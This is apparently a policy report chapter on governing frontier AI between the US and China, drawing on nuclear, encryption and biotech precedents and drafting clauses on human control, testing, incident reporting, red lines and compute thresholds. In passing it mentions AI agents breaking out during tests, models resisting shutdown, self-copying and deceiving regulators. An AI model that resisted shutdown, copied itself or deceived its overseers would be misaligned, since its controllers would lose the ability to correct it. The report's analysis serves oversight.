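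The defenders include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the chemical weapons watchdog. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. That is true, but it doesn't help a drafter choose between models. RSIS argues more specifically that the IAEA's practices of exchanging information and training specialists in poorer countries could carry over to AI. These practices don't depend on uranium, so the critics' objections barely apply to them. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international AI agency, arguing that the technology is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. An agency limited to information and training would be much easier to set up than one with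 powers of inspection, but it could not tell Washington whether Beijing was complying.

### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of this literature. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and followed up their references. The survey includes 43 works that are mainly about AI risks or governance, draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions, engage closely with a nuclear case, and make recommendations. These criteria suit a study of lessons, but they probably also favour writers who find the comparison useful, so the number of works is a poor measure of how widely experts accept the comparison.

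The works cover four areas: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. On the early years, the philosopher Toby Ord warned against leaving safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, so an AI developer should expect rivals to be close behind, with little time left for safety research at that stage. On strategy, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluded from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and gained from limiting the spread of weapons.

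The studies of institutions are more divided. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of those also stress its limits, including its trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. Mauricio Baker was more hopeful, arguing that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear treaties if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. His finding weakens the assumption that safety is an easy subject for rivals to start with. The works on domestic regulation are the most optimistic. One recommends adopting a principle from nuclear regulation that requires developers to show that their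 activities keep certain risks below a set level.

Hatz also reports weaknesses that scholars see in the method. Nuclear history is a single case, the surviving record may be biased, and nobody can test how different decisions in the 1940s would have turned out. AI is also changing so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change before researchers finish studying it. Hatz nevertheless defends three uses of the comparison that don't require the technologies to be alike. People can takes concepts such as deterrence from it, learn what fails, and use it to make radical proposals respectable. The lessons about what fails are the most useful to a drafter. Statesmen discussed international ownership of nuclear plants in 1946, which shows that such an idea can be considered, but the plan failed, so it is weak evidence that a similar one for AI would succeed.

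### Other technologies as models

Nuclear technology is only one possible precedent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares it with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these technologies because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. In the table, "dual use" means that a technology has both civil and military applications.

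| Technology | Security or safety risk | Dual use | Hard to enter the field | Physical assets to control | Kind of AI it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dangerous, costly, and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes | Low-risk |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | None: mainly a warning |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No, as of 1975 | No | Yes | Dangerous but easy to develop |

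The history of encryption is a warning about export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades. Vermeer found that this probably slowed its spread, but that determined users still got it and American software companies lost business. Some technical standards also kept a deliberately weak "export-grade" option, and researchers found security flaws linked to it as late as 2023.

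Vermeer concludes that AI resembles all four technologies in some ways but isn't fully like any of them. A drafter can therefore use different precedents for different parts of AI. Frontier training resembles nuclear technology fairly closely because it is expensive and needs hardware that is hard to hide. Once a developer publishes a capable open-weight model, altering it is more like genetic engineering. An agreement could apply inspections and thresholds to training, and rely on professional norms and national law for what people do with published models.

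### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer in people. Many leading scientists stopped their experiments, and a committee of scientists called for a voluntary worldwide pause until they understood the hazards better. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, later wrote that laboratories "universally observed" it. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that research should resume under specific restrictions, which US guidelines then adopted. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus.

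Asilomar is a better precedent for Cooper than anything in nuclear history, because the new technique had not yet harmed anyone. But it had advantages that AI lacks. According to Vermeer, the researchers were a small community, agreed that the risk was real, and kept to technical questions of safety. The pause was short and required little sacrifice. It bound scientists who worked openly, but did not stop the Soviet government from secretly expanding its biological weapons programme in the same decade.

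Agreement was harder when the debate involved ethics and more commercial interests. After researchers developed CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool, scientists asked for a pause on making heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies anyway. He had broken Chinese regulations and received a three-year prison sentence, but other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. When scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium, many of their leading colleagues opposed it.

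People in AI have also tried to slow its development. Vermeer notes that even many signatories of a 2023 letter calling for a pause ignored it. In 2026 more than a thousand people at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for a slowdown, according to Garton Ash, and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one too. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), thought it a bad sign that nearly everyone had suddenly agreed. A better reason for doubt is that the AI companies have kept developing new models, whereas the biologists stopped their own experiments before asking for rules.

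### What would an "AI Hiroshima" be?

The Hiroshima comparison suggests one terrible event whose meaning nobody could dispute. Chatham House offers several candidates, including AI failures that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, and a model that proves to be under much less human control than assumed. It also examines which past crises produced rules. The most productive crises had a clear cause, hurt all the major powers, and occurred in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions.

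The financial crisis of 2008 met these conditions. Every major economy had failing banks, regulators understood how the trouble spread, and central banks were already in place to act. New international rules on bank capital followed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. It led to reforms in Britain but little international governance, because no institution had the authority or a plan. The number of deaths does not determine whether rules follow. COVID-19 officially killed more than 7 million people, but governments quarrelled over its origin and competed for vaccines, and the agreement they eventually reached left important guidance vague or non-binding.

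An AI disaster could easily resemble COVID-19 in this respect. If an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off a country's electricity, some people would blame the model, and others the attackers, the company that released it or the utility's poor security. Damage to jobs, public trust or human control might also build up slowly, with no single day to remember. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, while climate change has moved slowly and prompted too little action despite fairly clear scientific agreement.

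Hiroshima is also a poor model for an event that is supposed to unite governments, because it was a deliberate attack that worked. The closest AI equivalent would be one country using AI to overwhelm another, and other countries would then probably rush to get the same capability. Governments would have more reason to cooperate after an AI accident that, like Chernobyl, crossed borders and helped nobody.

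### Whether smaller warnings can be enough

Governments have sometimes acted on a warning. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible, well before the worst harm to health could occur. UN officials had already worked toward an agreement, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. The near-miss of the Cuban missile crisis also helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had experienced that danger themselves, and it is hard to reproduce that experience with a technical report.

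Industries with good safety records learn from near-misses instead of waiting for a disaster to frighten leaders. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near-misses without assigning blame. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that US nuclear regulators require reports of many events that could have led to disaster, even if they came nowhere near it. AI has no such settled practice. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites findings by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that regulations and databases differ on whether a near-miss counts as an AI incident. Without a shared definition, one government could report a break-out by an AI agent as a serious warning while another did not record it.

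*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that credible near-misses could change public opinion and regulation enough to block further large increases in AI's capabilities. That could happen within one country, but for a near-miss to work as a warning between rivals, the country that did not suffer it also has to believe it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether researchers could stage a convincing warning under controlled conditions. The idea resembles the Franck group's proposal to demonstrate the atomic bomb on a barren island. If one government ran the demonstration alone, others would have reason to suspect that it had arranged the result, so American and Chinese experts would do better to run it together.

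Warnings are also more useful if a draft agreement is ready. American officials had drafted an amendment extending the ozone treaty to another group of gases years before governments agreed on one in 2016. Chatham House recommends preparing AI agreements the same way, with the main obligations settled in advance and separate parts that governments can adopt to suit the crisis. Preparing these drafts is probably the best use of the time while the United States and China won't accept binding limits.

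### Could the comparison backfire?

If AI resembles the bomb, a government may decide that it must race to build it, as Stalin decided about the bomb in August 1945. The nuclear comparison has already inspired proposals that include, according to Hatz, a government-led AI effort like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Chatham House notes that opponents of a slowdown often argue that superintelligence would give whoever built it first an advantage no rival could match. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) accepted that Anthropic's warning was serious but objected to using it as a pretext for escalating rivalry with Beijing.

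One reply is that such a lead may not last. American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb for the foreseeable future but lost it in four years, and Vermeer thinks a monopoly on frontier AI may be just as unrealistic. Models are easier to copy than bombs, so the lead could be even shorter. The other reply is that the nuclear comparison fails here. An atomic bomb does not act against its owner, but an AI system that its developers cannot control threatens them too, and the first country to build one may also be the first harmed by it.

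These replies will not persuade a government that expects its lead to last and its engineers to stay in control. Mentioning Hiroshima to such a government may well do more harm than good. A drafter can reduce that risk by leaving the bomb out of the text and describing the danger as an accident that either country could cause and both would suffer.

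## What the shared principles would have to say

Drafters of the principles Cooper asked for can start from texts that governments and scientists have already written. Seven ideas recur in these texts: human control, testing before release, independent checks, incident reporting, protection against misuse, security against theft, and bans on a few uses or behaviours. Most of these are easy to agree to as currently worded, because each government can decide what it has promised.

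### The texts a drafter can borrow from

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signed by the United States and China among others, contains qualifiers that preserve its signatories' freedom. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times and twice allows for differences in "national circumstances". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is more practical. It lists eleven actions for developers, though companies choose whether to follow them.

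China's position is in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which its foreign ministry published during a Shanghai conference in July 2025. In a speech to the same conference a year later, Xi Jinping called for AI that is "always under human control", according to the state news agency's transcript, *Full text* (Xi Jinping, 2026).

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners. They have met five times since October 2023, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In Beijing they wrote the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and in Venice the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). In Shanghai in 2025 they called for red lines and research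 on AI that is safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Their London statement of April 2026 is about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The statements are not binding, but they show what experts from both countries could accept.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and the Chinese developer Z.ai have signed it. Governments have almost no chance of meeting that deadline.

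The newest text is Burnham's Manchester Compact, which so far consists of four "guardrails" in a statement of 30 November 2026 from the Prime Minister's Office:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
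- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from "bad actors".

EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that this is a proposal no other government has yet agreed to. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

| Principle | Bletchley Declaration | G7 code | China: Action Plan and Xi's speech | IDAIS: Beijing, Venice, London | Global Call | Manchester Compact |
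|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Names "issues of control" as a risk | No general clause; developers should consider the risk of self-copying | Plan: "controllability". Xi: "always under human control" | No self-copying or self-improvement without human approval | Example: ban systems that nobody can shut down | People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in |
| Testing before release | Part of developers' "strong responsibility" | Yes, at several stages | Plan: build a testing system | Required by law above set levels of ability | Only for systems aimed at children | No explicit clause |
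| Independent checks | Governments build their own expertise | Some outside testing | Plan: platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments | Audits with access to staff, systems and records | Suggests an international verification body | Independent experts check developers |
| Incident reporting | None | "Work towards" it | Plan: share information. Xi: early warning | Reporting, shared databases, contingency plans | None | Developers report quickly |
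| Misuse | Names it as a risk, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Test for it and monitor it after release | Plan: make AI services traceable. Xi: prevent "malicious use" | Identity checks, monitoring, screening of DNA orders | Examples: bans on help with weapons and on releasing hacking agents | Keep AI from "bad actors" |
| Security of models | None | Secure storage, limited access, checks on insiders | None; both promote open source | Delays for dangerous open-weight models; nothing on theft | None | No explicit clause |
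| Red lines | None | No uses that undermine "democratic values" or aid terrorism | None | Five | Demands them but endorses no particular list | None beyond human control |

None of the governments' texts sets a number, a deadline or a named test. The most demanding clauses come from scientists, who can't commit any country to them.

### Human control

A clause on human control is meant to prevent loss of control over AI. Every text in the table touches on the subject, but people mean different things by "human control".

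Some people take control to mean that a person approves what an AI system does. The scientists at Beijing applied this narrowly, writing that no system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Requiring approval for every action would rule out most AI agents, which are useful because they work without asking. A country could also technically comply with such a rule by having an employee click "approve" thousands of times a day.

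Control can also mean the ability to stop a system. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American research institute MIRI, includes the quotation. This kind of control is the easiest to test, but if the wording is loose, a country could comply by building a switch that nobody has tried on a model that resists being shut down.

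Control can also mean the state's authority over companies. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2026 collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explained that the Chinese term for "controllability" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The idea of state authority also appears outside China, as when Burnham said that elected governments must shape AI's future. Under this meaning, a government could comply by putting officials inside an AI company even if the company's engineers couldn't stop its models. It could also accuse a foreign company of being out of control even if that company's off-switch worked.

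Xi's speech narrowed the gap a little. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati knew of no earlier time he had used the phrase about AI specifically. But she thought it unclear whether China's leaders share Western safety researchers' worry that an AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgment and power. American negotiators should therefore ask their Chinese counterparts what would count as a loss of control, and give examples of their own.

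Britain's wording has a different problem, because its first guardrail promises that AI "does what we want" and nobody can guarantee that. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute had just told Burnham there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable evidence that they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). A government that promises AI will do what we want will either break its promise at once or treat it as an aspiration. It can honestly promise instead to require certain precautions and to stop developers who do not take them.

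### Drafting a human-control clause

Suppose a negotiator begins with the sentence most governments would accept:

> Each party shall ensure that AI systems remain under human control.

"AI systems" includes every chatbot and spam filter, so no government could enforce the clause as written, and each would choose which systems to apply it to. "Human control" has the three meanings above, and "ensure" requires a guarantee that no one can give. The clause doesn't specify which humans must have control, so a model stolen and directed by a criminal gang would still count as under human control. It also doesn't specify when the duty begins. A developer could argue that a model still in the laboratory is an experiment and not yet a system, although the AI agents that broke out in mid-2026 did so during tests.

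A second draft could close most of these gaps:

The shared principles would have to commit each party to requiring that every developer of a frontier model in its jurisdiction, including public bodies, be able to halt all the copies it runs and cut off their access to outside systems. The developer would have to demonstrate this to assessors it has not chosen, before its staff begin using the model in their work and again before release, including in cases where the model has the means to resist. Developers could not let a model copy itself to outside computers, or let it train or alter a successor unless a named person has approved the project, can follow the work and can stop it. A developer that fails the demonstration or loses control of a model would have to halt the model and inform its government within 24 hours. No developer could publish a model's parameters until the assessors have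 judged the danger from copies that nobody can recall.

This version uses two of the meanings of control, requiring an off-switch for every AI system and a person's approval for only the most dangerous steps, so ordinary agents can keep working. It leaves out state authority over companies, though governments would need some authority to enforce the clause. The duty falls on the developer, who can comply even though nobody can guarantee how a model will behave.

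This wording still leaves loopholes. "Frontier model" needs a threshold, or a developer could avoid the clause by training a slightly smaller model. "Can follow the work" needs a test, because a manager may approve a research project that AI agents then carry out faster than anyone can read. Paragraph 3 also lets someone reckless approve a dangerous project. The parties would have to decide whether to prohibit some kinds of self-improvement even with approval, and the scientists at Beijing did not call for that.

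The words "including public bodies" would extend the clause to armies and intelligence agencies. Washington and Beijing would probably delete those words, since their leaders dealt with military AI separately in their Shenzhen statement. If so, the clause should at least still cover civilian developers working under military contracts. Otherwise a company could avoid it by getting military sponsorship for its model.

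### Testing before release

Testing is supposed to reveal whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a power grid, before its developer releases it. A weak wording would be "Developers should test their most capable models as appropriate." A country could sign this and let each company pick its own tests, keep the results to itself and release the model regardless of the results. The Bletchley Declaration is close to this. The G7 code is better because it lists what to test for, including help with biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves. But developers need only "devote attention" to these risks, and the code does not require a company to do anything if a model fails.

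The London statement proposes a strong version of the testing principle. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and would put them into a "legal compact" because voluntary promises are not enough. A country would then sometimes have to hold back its own company's model while a foreign competitor sold a similar one. Few governments would accept that unless the competitor's government had the same duty, which is a good reason to put testing in an international agreement rather than leave it to national law.

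The scientists at Venice had gone further. They suggested that independent experts might have to approve a developer's safety argument for the most capable models before any more training, as well as before release.

The two countries may also be testing different things. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's forum that China concentrates on the safety of applications and makes only modest demands of the underlying models. An application can pass a test of what it tells customers even if the model inside it can find unknown flaws in an operating system. The clause should therefore specify that the model itself be tested. China may be moving in this direction. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' abilities before release.

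### Independent checks

A company that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result, so independent checks are meant to catch what it misses or chooses not to disclose. The weak wording is "developers should consider outside testing", which would allow a country to let companies hire a friendly tester, give that tester a week with the finished product, and publish only the favourable findings. The scientists' version from Venice would have states require third-party audits, with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. Britain's third guardrail falls between the two, because it gives experts the ability to check but does not specify what they may see or what happens if they are alarmed by what they find.

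"Independent" is also ambiguous. An assessor from a government laboratory is independent of the developer but not of the government, which may want that developer to beat its foreign rivals. An auditor whom the developer pays has the opposite weakness. The agreement should require that developers not appoint their own assessors and that assessors' budgets not depend on the developer's success. A rival government would still want a way to check for itself.

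Drafters would find it harder to decide how much the checks must prove. The scientists at Venice wanted developers of the most capable models to present a "safety case", meaning a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community. At Beijing they had also put the burden of proof on developers, and mentioned mathematical proofs as one way to meet it. Engineers in other dangerous industries routinely present safety cases. But if the AI Security Institute is right about the current science, no developer could write a convincing one for a much more powerful model today, and the requirement would in practice halt development until the science improved. Some supporters want such a halt. Drafters who include the requirement should tell the governments about this effect, because a country that discovered it later would probably withdraw.

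### Reporting incidents

If a developer keeps quiet about a model that behaved dangerously, others may repeat the mistake. The G7 code asks companies to "work towards" sharing reports, including reports of attempts to get round safeguards, while protecting intellectual property. China's Action Plan would "promote" the sharing of information, but a country can follow both texts without ever reporting anything.

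A strong clause on incident reporting needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and a named recipient. The deadline could follow Britain's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham's guardrail on AI incidents has no deadline beyond "quick", and it seems to cover only reports from developers to governments and the public. Under that system, a government could classify an alarming report and not tell any other country about it.

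The principles would need to set two duties. Developers would report incidents to their own government, and governments would tell each other about those that could affect people abroad. The second duty is much harder for governments to accept, because a report may reveal how advanced a country's models are or where its computers are vulnerable. The scientists at Venice proposed that national authorities work together on a global plan for severe incidents. A reasonable minimum would be for the reporting country to share what happened and how to stop it, but be allowed to withhold the model's design.

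### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from private groups is the most promising subject for a US-China agreement, because neither government wants such groups to acquire powers that used to belong to states. The London statement predicted in April 2026 that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. In November someone attacked the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the Prime Minister's Office said the speed of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. AI's abilities in biology are advancing more slowly, but the scientists in London said that in two years the best models went from well below PhD-level experts to above them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

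Xi's phrase, "prevent abuses and malicious use", is a typical weak wording. Any government can say that it already does this, and each can decide which uses are malicious, including criticism of the government. The London statement offers more exact duties:

- Developers verify the identity of customers who want the most advanced hacking abilities, and monitor for misuse.
- Developers give trusted defenders early access to such a model so that they can repair flaws before others find them.
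- Governments require companies that make DNA to order to screen what their customers are buying.

These principles would require real changes from companies in both countries. The identity checks would also give an authoritarian government a respectable reason to collect the names of AI users. The scientists asked for privacy safeguards, and a treaty should require identity checks only for access to dangerous abilities, not for all chatbot use.

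The statement also shows how a text can change in translation. In English, "non-state actors" includes criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The official Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking company that works for a ministry would arguably fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The closing appeal refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These differences did no harm because the statement isn't binding. In an agreement between governments, differences like these could decide whether a country had broken it, so negotiators should agree on both versions line by line.

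Either definition leaves out hackers who work directly for a government. Cooper had warned about state-backed groups, and a clause limited to non-state actors would not address much of that threat, though governments would find it far easier to sign. A drafter could cover at least the proxies by adding a duty not to give private groups AI tools for attacking another country's hospitals, power or water.

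### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, can remove the safeguards without the developer knowing. Only the G7 code deals with this directly. Under the code, developers should keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" with limited access and watch for insiders who might steal them. That phrase is vague enough that a country could apply it to almost any locked server room. Strong wording would specify the attacker the defences must withstand, such as a well-funded foreign intelligence service, and require outsiders to test the defences by trying to break in.

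American officials would like such a clause partly because they fear theft by China, so Beijing may see it as a request to help protect an American lead. But Chinese developers now have valuable models of their own. Arcesati noted press reports that China might restrict access to its open-source models, possibly because it worries about technology leaking abroad. Each government may come to want the clause to protect its own companies. Negotiators can also justify it by pointing to a danger that both governments accept, that a terrorist group could steal a model.

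The disagreement over publishing model weights is sharper. Xi urged countries to "encourage open source", and the Action Plan would build international open-source communities, though with safety guidelines. Schaefer saw a commercial and political motive in this, since free Chinese models can make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A clause that banned open-weight models would immediately lose China's support. The scientists in London took a middle position, in which developers would delay releasing models with dangerous hacking abilities and try removing the most hazardous biology from the training data of open-weight models. They admitted that removing data will not last as a solution on its own, but thought it might slow the spread while better safeguards are developed.

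### Red lines

A red line prohibits something no matter how useful it might be. The clearest one that Washington and Beijing share concerns nuclear weapons. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The wording is short and leaves little doubt about which decision it covers. Both countries gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither wanted AI to control its nuclear weapons.

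The five red lines from Beijing are more ambitious. Under them, no AI system should copy or improve itself without approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks, or consistently deceive its designers and regulators about any of this. Each contains a word that a lawyer could exploit. A country that used AI to plan and run a cyberattack could keep an officer at the keyboard and say the system was not acting "autonomously". A company could deny that any increase in its system's influence was "undue". The scientists knew the lines were rough, and asked for methods to make them testable before any model came close to crossing them.

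Supporters of red lines are hopeful that states can agree on them. The Global Call describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" among states, and its organisers report that the same six subjects came up at each of their workshops, including loss of control, hacking and weapons of mass destruction. The report on one of those workshops, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), lists seven subjects and adds that the participants did not fully agree on the specific lines. People who attend such workshops already favour red lines, so their agreement on subjects is only modest evidence that governments would agree. It is also much easier to agree on a subject than on where to draw the line. The Global Call's examples include a ban on mass surveillance, which it notes all 193 members of UNESCO adopted in a 2021 recommendation. China is one of those members,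 but the recommendation isn't binding and did not stop governments from watching their citizens.

A weak red line, such as "no unacceptable uses of AI", would let every country carry on as before. A strong one specifies an act and who is responsible: "No party shall permit anyone in its jurisdiction to release a model that gives a non-expert working instructions for a biological weapon." Specialists in each field can help with the details. The international chemical weapons watchdog, for instance, has begun listing ways people might misuse AI to make such weapons.

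### What "safety" covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials use it for much more than accidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese safety assessment may therefore cover what a chatbot says about the Communist Party as well as whether it can help build a weapon. One of the more useful ideas in the Action Plan is that countries recognise each other's safety assessments. If the agreement did not define safety, an American developer might have to pass a political test to sell in China, and the US government would have recognised that test as legitimate.

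Western and Chinese texts both have political content. Under the G7 code, developers should not build systems that "undermine democratic values", a phrase Beijing will not accept. Xi asked that AI not erode "the diversity of world civilizations", and a new Chinese initiative on AI agents calls for respect for "diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina's forum. Governments could use either Chinese phrase to defend censorship. Xi also wanted countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which Beijing could cite against American export controls.

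The simplest remedy is to leave "safety" out of the operative clauses and list the harms instead: mass casualties, damage to essential services, and models that people cannot stop. Another sentence could say that the agreement does not cover the political content of a model's output. Each country would keep its own rules on speech, as it would without an agreement.

### A short list or a long one

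Some democracies might sign a long list that included all seven principles in their strong form, and perhaps clauses on jobs, children and human rights. The Global Call cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as proof that determined countries can make binding rules without the largest military powers. But every country that gives up landmines removes some from the world, whereas an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the developers of nearly all frontier models. Its members could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, as the scientists at Beijing suggested.

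More clauses would not necessarily attract more countries, either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that when the UN consulted widely before its 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group whose top priority was help for countries to build their own AI abilities, while most other groups put safety first. The American speaker at the dialogue emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. A chapter on aid might win over developing countries without making the United States more willing to sign.

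A short list has the opposite danger. Negotiators may keep every country on board by making each clause vaguer, which would produce another text like the Bletchley Declaration. They can avoid this by covering fewer subjects and keeping each clause precise. Existing texts suggest four subjects that both Washington and Beijing might accept: the ability to halt a frontier model, testing for hacking and biological weapons capabilities before release, warnings about serious incidents, and keeping those capabilities from criminals and terrorists. The chair's statement from the July 2026 Shanghai conference supports the emphasis on hacking, since it warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026).

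Stricter rules on audits, stolen weights and open-weight models could go into separate protocols for countries that are ready to accept them. Governments might sign the core, claim credit and ignore the protocols, so the core should include a date on which the parties must review them. Even so, four exact duties that cover American and Chinese developers would probably prevent more harm than seven that leave them out.

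## Turning the principles into standards that can be tested

To turn a principle into a standard, negotiators must decide which models it covers, which ability is dangerous, how to test for it, what result is acceptable, and what happens when a model fails. For example, Washington and Beijing might both accept the principle of keeping advanced hacking tools from criminals. A standard based on it could read:

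- Coverage: models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- Dangerous ability: breaking into a well-defended company network on the instructions of someone with no hacking skills.
- Test: attacks on practice networks that the developer has not seen.
- Pass level: no successful break-in in 300 attempts.
- Consequence: the developer may not release the model until it has added safeguards and the model has passed a second test.

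Few real rules are this complete. Governments have mostly been exact about coverage and vague about the rest.

### Which models are covered

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. For AI, the quantity has mostly been the number of operations used in training. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test:

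training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word-pieces in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well above 10^25, the threshold beyond which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. But it is about a third of 10^26, the threshold in California's 2025 law SB 53 and in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked. A model trained on the same amount of text would reach the American threshold at about 1.1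 trillion parameters. A 400-billion-parameter model would stay under the European threshold if it were trained on fewer than about 4.2 trillion tokens.

The parties would also have to agree on how to count operations. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time would need 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same text, which puts it below both thresholds even though it is larger than the first model. The parties would also have to decide whether to include the computing a developer uses for later rounds of training.

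Training cost is another possible measure. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at $100 million. Costs are easy to explain to legislators, but the price of computing differs between countries and changes every year, so a cost threshold would work poorly in an agreement between the United States and China.

### Why computing thresholds weaken

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large groups of chips that governments can monitor and models trained below the threshold are harmless. Better algorithms, already a problem for chip controls, are making the second condition harder to meet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such improvements the most widely discussed threat to these rules. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations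 to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, below even the EU's threshold.

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by using more computation each time it runs, for example by having it make many attempts at a problem or reason at length before answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when it runs. None of the threshold rules Ansari compared counts this additional computation.

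*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting the computing used to run a model, but that would be hard before release, since a developer does not know how much computing its customers will buy. Cloud companies could watch for heavy use. Ansari found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, but none would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. It would be simpler for assessors to test each model with as much computing as a well-funded attacker could afford.

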